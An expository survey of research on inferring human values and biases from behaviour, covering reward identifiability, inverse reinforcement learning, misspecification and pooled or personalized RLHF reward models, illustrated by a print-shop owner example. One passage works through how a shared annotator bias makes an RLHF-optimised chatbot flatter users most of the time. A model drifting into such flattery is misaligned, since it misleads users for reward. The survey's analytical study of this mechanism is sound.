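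Some features of a person's rewards remain hidden in every environment. For example, the owner's rewards may depend on whether the local economy is booming. Adding any fixed amount to all her rewards during a boom would not change her choices, because nothing she does can start or prolong one. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the situation changes only according to its own past, we cannot identify the reward function however many choosers we observe. This does not affect predictions of what she will do, but it would matter for a machine that could influence the economy, because her choices are no evidence of how much she would want it to.

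Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less information than identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues simulated choosers crossing a grid in a wind they could not control. Observing four choosers, each in a different wind, did not identify the reward function but was enough to predict the best route in any other wind. They also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Two environments gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward function, but were enough to predict the firm's behaviour when productivity varied far more.

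When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments identified the weights exactly. This result is the strongest case for a structured prior, but the structure has to be right. In the print shop, choices from a single environment identify a liking for company if we assume that rewards depend only on who is on the shift, but a liking for making offers if we assume that they depend only on who gets the offer. Both assumptions fit the choices perfectly.

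### Efficiency and identification

Choices that identify a reward function in principle can still be of little use in practice. If the share of relatives who accept fell only to 95%, the rank test would still succeed. But an owner who likes having relatives around would offer them the shift 84.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for an owner who likes making the offer. Telling the two owners apart with any confidence would take nearly 4,000 decisions, or over 300 years at one decision a month.

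A good prior reduces the number of choices an observer needs. The group norm in the Moral Machine model helped in this way, and it would have stopped mattering with enough varied judgments from each respondent. But the employee's 83% would still depend on the other owners however long he watched his employer under the old conditions. A designer can tell these two kinds of help apart by asking whether the prior's influence would disappear with unlimited data of the kind the system will actually see.

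### Preferring simple reward functions

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose rewards may change over time, which adds to the ambiguity. They try two assumptions, that the rewards change rarely and that the rewards are built from a few features. They call these assumptions priors, but each is a rule for selecting the simplest reward function that fits, not a probability distribution.

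The sale of the print shop shows how assuming that values rarely change can help identify them. Suppose the owner makes one last offer, for a month when she will no longer be there. If she likes having relatives around, she has no reason to prefer one, so the chance that she chooses a relative is 50%. If she likes making relatives the offer, the chance is 86%. Now suppose owners who sell make such offers to relatives only half the time. An observer who allows values to change every month could say that the owners suddenly stopped enjoying the offers. An observer who prefers explanations with fewer changes would conclude that they had liked the company all along. Cao and colleagues proved that a reward function that stays the same over time can be identified up to a constant in this way, if the end date and the value of the final situation are known and the possible actions are varied enough.

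Shehab and colleagues find the fewest changes by working backwards from the last step. They extend one reward function as far as it can explain the choices, then start another. They prove that this finds the minimum in polynomial time. Finding the fewest features is harder, so they use a standard approximation.

They tested the first method on simulated agents that moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, while their rewards changed five times. The last column measures how well the periods between changes matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give:

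| Simulated journeys | Changes found, on average | Match with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

No one can observe a person living through the same period 200,000 times, so these figures concern what is possible in principle. With less data, the method found too few changes, which for a person would mean treating a real change in values as noise.

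In a second experiment, the rewards came from two features, being at home and being at water. The second method recovered a reward function that predicted behaviour in two altered grids almost as well as the true one, and better than two earlier methods did. However, the true rewards were designed to be simple, and many pairs of features can generate the same rewards. Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, which an observer of real people could not do.

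### Acting on a set of reward functions

A system can also keep every reward function that fits and choose an action that is acceptable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. The system can also use the size of that loss to judge whether it knows enough to act.

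In one simulated example, a person named Alice values three items along a road. The system has six pieces of feedback from her and must estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The reward functions that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The system picks the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward function from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true answer is 0.39. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback doesn't determine which way Alice prefers to steer, and a cautious system would ask her for more.

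In the print shop, the employee might assume only that his employer doesn't dislike having relatives around or making them offers. The reward functions that fit then put the chance that she would offer a relative the shift, once relatives usually declined, between 54% and 86%. A prediction of 70%, the midpoint, would be off by at most 16 percentage points. Without the assumption, the chance could be almost anything.

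This approach ignores what he knows about the other ten owners. Lazzati and Metelli look at the worst case because they assume no probability distribution over reward functions, but a hierarchical model supplies one. Its forecast of 60% will be better on average if she resembles the other owners, and worse if she is unusual. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* proposes a compromise between the two, starting from one prior, considering others close to it, and making the decision that holds up best across them. If the employee allows any probability from 70% to 95% that she likes having relatives around, his forecasts range from 56% to 64%. If that range is too wide for his decision, he needs to see what she does when her relatives start turning her down.

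## Separating values from biases

The softmax formula allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. The print shop owner may believe that strangers steal far more often than they do, which would push all her hiring in the same direction. An observer who doesn't know a person's systematic errors, or biases, must infer both the biases and the values from the same choices.

### Planners and rewards

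Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this is possible. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If π is the person's behaviour, meaning what they would do in every situation, then

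p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and has to find the planner p and the reward function R. When the planner is known, choices in new environments can often identify the reward function. Here the planner is unknown, so a different planner can always make a wrong reward function fit the new choices.

The first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. For example, the owner might want to ruin her shop but plan so badly that she runs it well.

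So we cannot learn anything about R from behaviour without making assumptions about the planner. This makes it risky for an AI system to act on the person's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

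Researchers usually get around such results by preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived, so one might expect this preference to exclude it. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd, or "degenerate", pairs are among the simplest that fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the owner | How a system would help her |
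|---|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Any action would do |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does what she least wants | Do anything she would not do |

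They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the owner's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour, so any pair that fits becomes a program for her behaviour once the instruction to run it is added. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 9,950 bits. Each degenerate pair needs only the program for her behaviour plus a line or two of code, perhaps 10,050 bits in all, which is close to the minimum.

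In a sensible pair, the owner might care about her relatives and overestimate theft. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such pairs are longer because they have to specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for things. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include that difference. They can't prove that sensible pairs are longer, and present it as a conjecture.

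Even if the conjecture is false, any pair (p, R) has a reversed pair (−p, −R) that produces the same behaviour and is about as simple. A preference for simplicity therefore gives little reason to think that the owner loves her family and acts on that love fairly well, rather than that she hates them and is systematically bad at acting on that hatred.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair of planner and reward function is written as the single digit 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a reasonable language to express certain basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. They acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

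Even if the two pairs are about equally simple, small differences between languages could strongly affect which one the prior favours. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a language that made the reversed pair ten bits longer would favour the sensible one by about 1,000 to 1. Another language could favour the reversed pair just as strongly, and the owner's behaviour gives no reason to choose one language over the other, so choosing one would amount to making an assumption about her values.

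Other measures of complexity do not solve the problem either. A measure that includes running time doesn't exclude the first degenerate pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function still allows at least one degenerate pair in which that part is trivial. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a combination that uses the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest can still meet this requirement.

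An observer might do better by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob and calling his confident bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. They write a short program for each version of Alice. Both programs make the same call, but one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. To use this evidence on a real person, however, the observer would have to know which brain activity represents the cards.

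Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone cannot provide. Softmax choice is a strong assumption of this kind. They hope weaker ones will be enough.

### Shared bias in a hierarchical model

A hierarchical model learns what people typically value, so perhaps it could also learn how biased they typically are. Suppose each owner in town chooses as if a relative were worth a certain number of units more than an equally good stranger. For owner i, this premium is

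xᵢ = vᵢ + bᵢ

where vᵢ is how much more she values helping a relative, and bᵢ is the effect of an exaggerated fear that strangers steal. Suppose the employee has seen so many choices that he knows every owner's premium exactly, and the average is 4. The average owner might have a value of 4 and no bias, or a value of 1 and a bias of 3. Both explanations give the same probability to every choice, so however many owners he observes, the odds between them stay where his prior put them.

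To see what the model does learn, let values and biases vary independently, each with a normal distribution:

vᵢ ~ Normal(m_v, s_v²) and bᵢ ~ Normal(m_b, s_b²)

xᵢ ~ Normal(m_v + m_b, s_v² + s_b²)

The employee can work out the two sums from the premiums, but not how much of each comes from value and how much from bias. He can still use his prior to estimate the average value. If his priors for the average value and the average bias are both centred on 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively, he will estimate the average value at 3.2, give or take 0.9. Observing more owners will not reduce that uncertainty.

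The same uncertainty affects his estimate for each individual. Suppose one owner has a premium of 6. The best estimate of her value is

m_v + (6 − 4) × s_v² / (s_v² + s_b²)

| How owners differ | If the average value is 4 and the average bias 0 | If the average value is 1 and the average bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their values | 6 | 3 |
| Equally in both | 5 | 2 |
| Only in their biases | 4 | 1 |

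All six estimates fit the same data. Partial pooling moves the estimate for an unusual owner towards the group average, which doesn't help if the whole group has the same bias.

Differences between owners do help if the employee knows something about how the bias varies. Suppose some owners have installed cameras and learned how rarely strangers steal, and their average premium is only 1, compared with 4 among owners without cameras. If the cameras removed the fear, and both groups care equally about relatives, the average bias among owners without cameras is 3. But people who install cameras may already be less attached to their relatives. Finding that premiums cluster around 1 and 4 would not be enough to show which group is biased, because the owners at 4 might be afraid of strangers, or the owners at 1 might be overanxious about seeming to play favourites.

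A reward model can absorb a shared bias in the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the learned reward r into two parts:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Here q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a feature that annotators reward although it doesn't make the answer more acceptable, and α is the weight on q. RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose α is 0.6, an honest answer has a q of 0.8 and an s of 0, and a flattering one has a q of 0.5 and an s of 0.8. The flattering answer gets a reward of 0.62 and the honest one 0.48. A chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would flatter 53% of the time if λ were 1, but 94% of the time if λ were 0.05. Hiring more annotators with the same weakness for flattery would only make the estimate of r more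 precise.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes letting β vary between responses instead of using one value for all. A lower β reduces the influence of a judgment that is probably biased. But as long as β is positive, the judgment still counts in favour of the answer the annotator chose, so lowering β weakens the effect of a shared bias without reversing it.

### Slightly wrong choice models

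Any choice model simple enough to use will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward function. They count two reward functions as close if both give similar rankings of possible ways of behaving. A wrong β doesn't matter by this measure, because it only rescales the rewards. But an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, or in what the observer thinks each action leads to, can produce a very different reward function. Small errors in the observed behaviour can too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the results about discount rates and consequences should apply to most choice models.

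The owner's monthly offers of the evening shift illustrate the problem. Her discount rate is 0.9, so her offers fit any reward function for which 0.9 times the value of having a relative around, plus the value of making the offer, equals 1.8. If the observer thinks the rate is 0.91, a function that gives 200 to having a relative around and −180.2 to making the offer fits her choices. At her true rate, that function gives a total of −0.2 instead of 1.8, which would mean she prefers a stranger.

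This mistake requires enormous values that nearly cancel out. If the prior allowed only values between 0 and 2, the same error in the discount rate would change the total by at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one remains among them. A structured prior could therefore make inference less sensitive to small modelling errors, as well as reducing the data needed. It would not remove a large shared bias, because values of 4 and 1 can both be plausible.

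Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward, but their proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model in exactly the actions the observer sees. They then assume, roughly, that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Under this assumption,

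expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between actual and assumed behaviour

where c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Improving the choice model then lowers the limit on the error. They acknowledge that some simple navigation problems break the assumption.

They tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning a task. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers could infer the pad's location more accurately when the model they assumed was closer to how people played.

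Hong and colleagues treated the landing pad's position as a single unknown number and assumed that the data could identify it. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function, which largely explains why their conclusions are much more pessimistic. Human values are more complicated than the position of a landing pad, but a prior with a few well-chosen principles would bring the problem closer to the one Hong and colleagues studied.

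Some errors in the model do more damage than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that inference based on softmax is robust to many kinds of error, but not if it assumes that people always choose the best option, which makes it robust to none. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers observers who are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper can't judge a cheaper product on its merits, a robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the shopper likes the other product's flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot infers nearly the opposite of what the person wants. An observer may make the same kind of error in the print shop example if the stranger's application was lost in the post, because the stranger was then never an option.

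A bias can even help an observer infer a person's values, if the observer models the bias correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

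### Learning the biases

Early attempts to infer biases and preferences together used a short list of known biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allowed for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + k × d) of its full value. If k is 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.4 against 3.2). Someone who discounts like this may make a sensible plan and then abandon it when a temptation is close.

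In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person ate at a doughnut shop on two days, then on the third took a long detour that avoided the shop and ate at a vegetarian café. A model that includes no biases infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the third day as noise. Their model considered preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together, and gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. It could infer this because it assumed that people plan well apart from the biases it included and some noise. If the person had a bias the model left out, the model might attribute its effect to a preference.

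*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that some problems need less detailed assumptions. It considers people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and must trade one kind of mistake against another. Under the paper's conditions, an observer can identify the exact trade-off even if the person does not decide optimally, and greater uncertainty makes this easier.

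Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network to learn how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough, because a person who always minimises the opposite of their rewards also plans consistently, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

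They tested the methods on simulated people moving around grids. Some were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks. The table gives the average reward that a perfect planner earned by following the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum:

| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person always chooses the best option | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
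| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last method was almost useless for finding out what people wanted but very good at predicting what they would do. When the person was optimal, it predicted 72% of their actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the method that started from a near-optimal planner. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. A developer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that was worse at finding out what people wanted.

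The network was also an imperfect planner. For an optimal person, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the network. Shah and colleagues concluded at the time that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. It avoids the loss because it doesn't learn a planner. On the grids from 2019, a version of this method came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

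They also tested it on simulated robot arms. In one test, the arm only gestured towards where an object should go, without picking it up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards, while methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. The method also worked when the behaviour was consistently wrong, such as reaching towards a point away from the goal, as long as the behaviour still indicated where the goal was.

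Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the posterior mean of the reward function given the behaviour. The prior is the distribution of rewards in the training examples. The method therefore learns a prior from many cases, as a hierarchical model does, but from cases where the true reward is known. New behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training examples. If shop owners started to hide their favouritism, the network could infer the wrong rewards.

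The researchers in these experiments knew the rewards because they had set them, but nobody can look up how much the print shop owner values her relatives. If developers ask owners like her, those with an exaggerated fear of theft may report a premium of 4, and the network will learn to infer 4. If developers instead ask experts who correct for the fear, it will learn to infer 1. Developers could also train the network on games where they tell people what to aim for, but Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who plays a game impatiently may be very patient with her nephew.

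### Interventions that reveal a bias

Some errors disappear as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer what a person wants by watching them gradually learn to act well. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. But a person who misperceives the results of their own choices may never learn to act well.

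In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask when an observer can detect such a bias. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed chance of success. For each pick, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the picks but not the results.

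A static bias always distorts the results in the same way. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, so an option with a true success rate of μ appears to have a rate of

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Suppose the print shop owner notices every good result from a hire but overlooks half of the bad ones (u = 1, v = 0.5). If strangers work out 50% of the time and relatives 80%, she will think the rates are 75% and 90%. An unbiased owner whose hires really worked out at those rates would learn the same things and make each choice with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds however long the observer watches, so no method that uses only the hiring choices can tell the two owners apart better than guessing would. In their simulations, three methods of telling biased from unbiased users were right 50% of the time.

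The theorem applies to an observer who does not know the true success rates. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the real results could tell the users apart. The employee would therefore learn more from finding out how the owner's past hires performed than from watching her hire more people.

The other bias they study is their version of confirmation bias, in which the more confident a user is that an option is good, the more likely the user is to overlook its failures. They prove that such a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever. In a simulation with four options, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 rounds.

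The observer can detect this bias by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon the option, but a biased one will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the bias is strong enough and the user is confident enough at the start, the observer can identify the type of user from the next pick, to any chosen level of accuracy, after a finite run of failures. In one simulation, their formula guaranteed success after 260 forced failures, but 16 were enough to separate the two types well. When users could choose freely and the observer intervened only when they picked the option being tested, separating the types took 27 rounds.

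The simulated user in this test mistook at least 99% of failures for successes, so 16 is not a realistic estimate for ordinary confirmation bias. As the bias gets weaker, the two types of user become harder to separate. Forcing failures also provides no information about a static bias in which the user recognises every failure but misses some successes (v = 0). It is still unknown which interventions would identify other static biases, and whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

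No people took part, and Biechy and colleagues do not recommend the test for real use. They note that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users and might drive them away. They also say that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and suggest using real, verifiable evidence in low-stakes settings where people have consented. For example, the employee could show the owner the shop's actual theft records. If her premium then fell from 4 to 1, he would have good evidence that fear accounted for most of it. If it stayed at 4, she might be ignoring the records, or she might never have been afraid of theft.

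### Whether agreement is enough

People routinely distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Few people would conclude from the smoking alone that this person does not want to be healthy. A psychologist could reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that since people make such judgments, and often agree about them, they must share assumptions that a machine could copy.

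Evans and colleagues found some evidence that people consider biases when they infer preferences. They showed participants a map of someone who was heading to the vegetarian café but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way instead. Participants who knew that the person was familiar with the area and usually chose the café rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Participants without this information more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. In another experiment, 50 people saw the two doughnut lunches and the detour to the café, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. With so few people, 54% is not reliably different from an even split, but it suggests that many of them did not just count lunches.

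Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in these judgments, and take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, since they could not make the judgments without any. A machine that copied these assumptions could rule out the degenerate pairs, because hardly anyone would suggest, for example, that the owner hates everything she does. That would be a large practical gain, and one way to achieve it is supervised reward inference, with people's judgments as the training labels.

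But agreement between observers does not show that they are right, for the same reason that agreement between shop owners does not show that they are unbiased. If all the observers share an error, asking more of them will not reveal it. In the experiments by Stanley and colleagues, for example, the students on average overestimated one another's envy.

People also agree less than the reply suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking people about themselves is not enough either. They know things about their own wishes that observers cannot see, but their answers about their values can change with the order of the questions, and they often overlook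 their own biases.

Evidence can test some of the assumptions, such as whether strangers steal as often as the owner thinks and whether she would hire differently if she knew the true figure. Suppose she studies the records, accepts them, and her premium falls from 4 to 2. The remaining 2 may be how much she values her relatives. It may also include a fear that she knows is unfounded but cannot get rid of, or a wish to work among people she has known all her life. Most observers would call the fear a bias and the wish a value, and the owner might agree. But if she said that her peace of mind mattered to her whatever the theft figures were, no one could show from her hiring record that she was mistaken.

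## Reward models that pool across people

Developers who train language models on human feedback rarely try to separate values from biases. The standard method fits one reward function to everybody's comparisons, as if all annotators wanted the same thing and their answers differed only by chance. A hierarchical model would give each person their own reward function and use other people's comparisons to estimate what that person's own comparisons don't determine. Several recent methods do part of this.

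### One reward for everyone

The Bradley–Terry model is softmax choice between two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, so answer 1 has a probability of

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = F(r₁ − r₂)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If the comparisons are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

L(r) = Π F(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Training adjusts the network to maximize the logarithm of L. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, training is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

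Nothing in L records who made each comparison. Suppose annotators choose answer 1 over answer 2 in a share p of their comparisons, and let d be r₁ − r₂. The average log-likelihood of a comparison is

p × log F(d) + (1 − p) × log F(−d)

The likelihood is highest when F(d) = p, so the fitted gap in reward is log(p / (1 − p)). This gap measures how often the annotators as a group choose answer 1. It matches the strength of each annotator's preference only if they are all alike.

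*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. If each person picks their preferred kind 90% of the time, the fitted rewards are:

| Reward fitted to | Lead of the direct answer | Predicted chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% | 2.20 | 90% |
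| The 40% | −2.20 | 10% |
| Everyone | 0.32 | 58% |

Nobody in this population chooses the direct answer 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the direct answer's small lead. With the strong optimisation from the flattery example (λ = 0.05), a chatbot that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the direct one 99.8% of the time. The problem also grows with the number of topics. If people divide 60–40 on three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and style, only 22% of them are in the majority on all three.

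Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when annotators come from groups with different rewards, a single reward function has some error that a larger or more flexible network cannot remove. This minimum error rises as the groups disagree more.

With three or more answers, a single reward function can fail to match people's preferences even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank a short answer first, a friendly one second and a thorough one third. Another third rank them friendly, thorough, short, and the rest rank them thorough, short, friendly. Two-thirds then prefer short to friendly, two-thirds prefer friendly to thorough, and two-thirds prefer thorough to short. To match these shares, a reward function would need a gap of log 2, or 0.69, for each pair. But the gaps from short to friendly to thorough and back to short must add up to 0, and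 these add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle like this to explain why richer features can make a single reward worse. A network whose features don't distinguish the short answer from the thorough one can't represent a real preference between them, but it also avoids a conflict it could not resolve. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable error into a part due to coarse features and a part due to conflicting comparisons. In data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, adding features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The conflict comes from fitting one ranking to everyone, so a separate reward function for each of the three groups would fit perfectly.

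### Partial pooling

Fitting each person separately, or no pooling, avoids these conflicts but leaves very little data per person. Complete pooling, with one fit for everybody, has plenty of data but ignores the differences. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate for person j = ωⱼ × (estimate from j's own data) + (1 − ωⱼ) × (population average)

ωⱼ = τ² / (τ² + Vⱼ)

The weight ωⱼ lies between 0 and 1. The term τ² is the variance of the true quantity across people, and Vⱼ is the sampling variance of the estimate from person j's own data. If people hardly differ, τ² is close to 0 and everyone's estimate stays near the average. If person j has supplied a lot of data, Vⱼ is close to 0 and their estimate relies almost entirely on that data.

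The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Let the prior for person j be normal with mean μ and variance τ², and let their own data give an estimate x with normal error of variance V. The posterior mean weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

(x/V + μ/τ²) / (1/V + 1/τ²) = (τ² × x + V × μ) / (τ² + V)

If x is the average of n ratings, each with noise variance s², then V = s²/n and ω = n / (n + s²/τ²). This has the same form as the marble formula, with s²/τ² replacing α as the number of imaginary observations.

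A full hierarchical model keeps a probability distribution over μ and τ². A common shortcut, empirical Bayes, estimates both from everyone's data and then treats them as known. With many people, this adds little error. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) simulated 1,394 people and found that estimating μ and τ², rather than knowing their true values, raised the average squared error by about 0.2%.

### How people use a rating scale

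Raj applied partial pooling to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated their answers from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a single reward model on pooled comparisons. For each of the 1,394 raters with at least six usable ratings, Raj then fitted a line that converts the model's score into that person's rating:

rating = slope × model's score + baseline

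The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in predicting ratings that Raj had held back:

| Method | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| No conversion | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced it by 7.0%, so most of the gain came from letting people differ at all. Partial pooling outperformed the single line once a person had given five ratings, whereas separate lines needed 20 to break even. With only three ratings, partial pooling was worse than the single line. Its gain fell to 5.9% when Raj held back whole conversations. On that test, a method from *P-GenRM* (2026) that sorts users into learned types achieved a gain of 8.1%.

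PEBS pools how people use a rating scale, not their abstract values. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a single line and partial pooling both predicted which answer a person preferred with 68.34% accuracy. Pooling only the baselines reduced the error by 7.5%, while pooling only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from baselines appeared even when Raj shuffled the model's scores at random, so most of the improvement came from learning that some people give higher marks than others. A person would have a shallow slope if they cared little about the answers or if they avoided the ends of the scale, but Raj attributes the differences in slope mainly to values.

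Calibrated ratings can still affect what a chatbot learns, because training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. When Raj relabelled the comparisons with corrected scores and retrained one language model on them, the model's accuracy on new people's comparisons rose by 12.9 percentage points.

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English predicted the slopes and baselines. Only the link between gender and baseline was reliable, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Demographic group norms, like the cultural norms in the model of moral learning, would therefore add little here, although values may be more closely tied to demographic group than marking habits are.

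The method also failed with some base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. Raj used a dataset that scores answers on five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, and treated the qualities as if they were five raters. With reward models trained to score coherence, partial pooling cut the error on coherence by 42% for one base model, Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures, the reward model's scores had bunched together, which left little variation for a line to convert, but Raj does not claim that this caused the failures. The test did not involve differences between individual people, and on PRISM the method helped with all three base models that Raj tried.

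### Learning the ways in which people differ

Other methods pool the preferences themselves. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) gives each person their own ordering of a set of items and shrinks it towards a central ordering. This suits a fixed list of items, but a chatbot's answers are nearly always new, so the system has to apply what it learns about a person to answers it hasn't seen before.

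Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do this with a low-rank reward model, which assumes that people differ in only a few ways. A network learns a small set of reward functions R₁, R₂, … that everyone shares, and person i has a weight for each:

rᵢ(answer) = wᵢ₁ × R₁(answer) + wᵢ₂ × R₂(answer) + …

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Training fits the shared functions and the weights together by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood, this time with a record of who made each comparison. For a new person, the system keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights.

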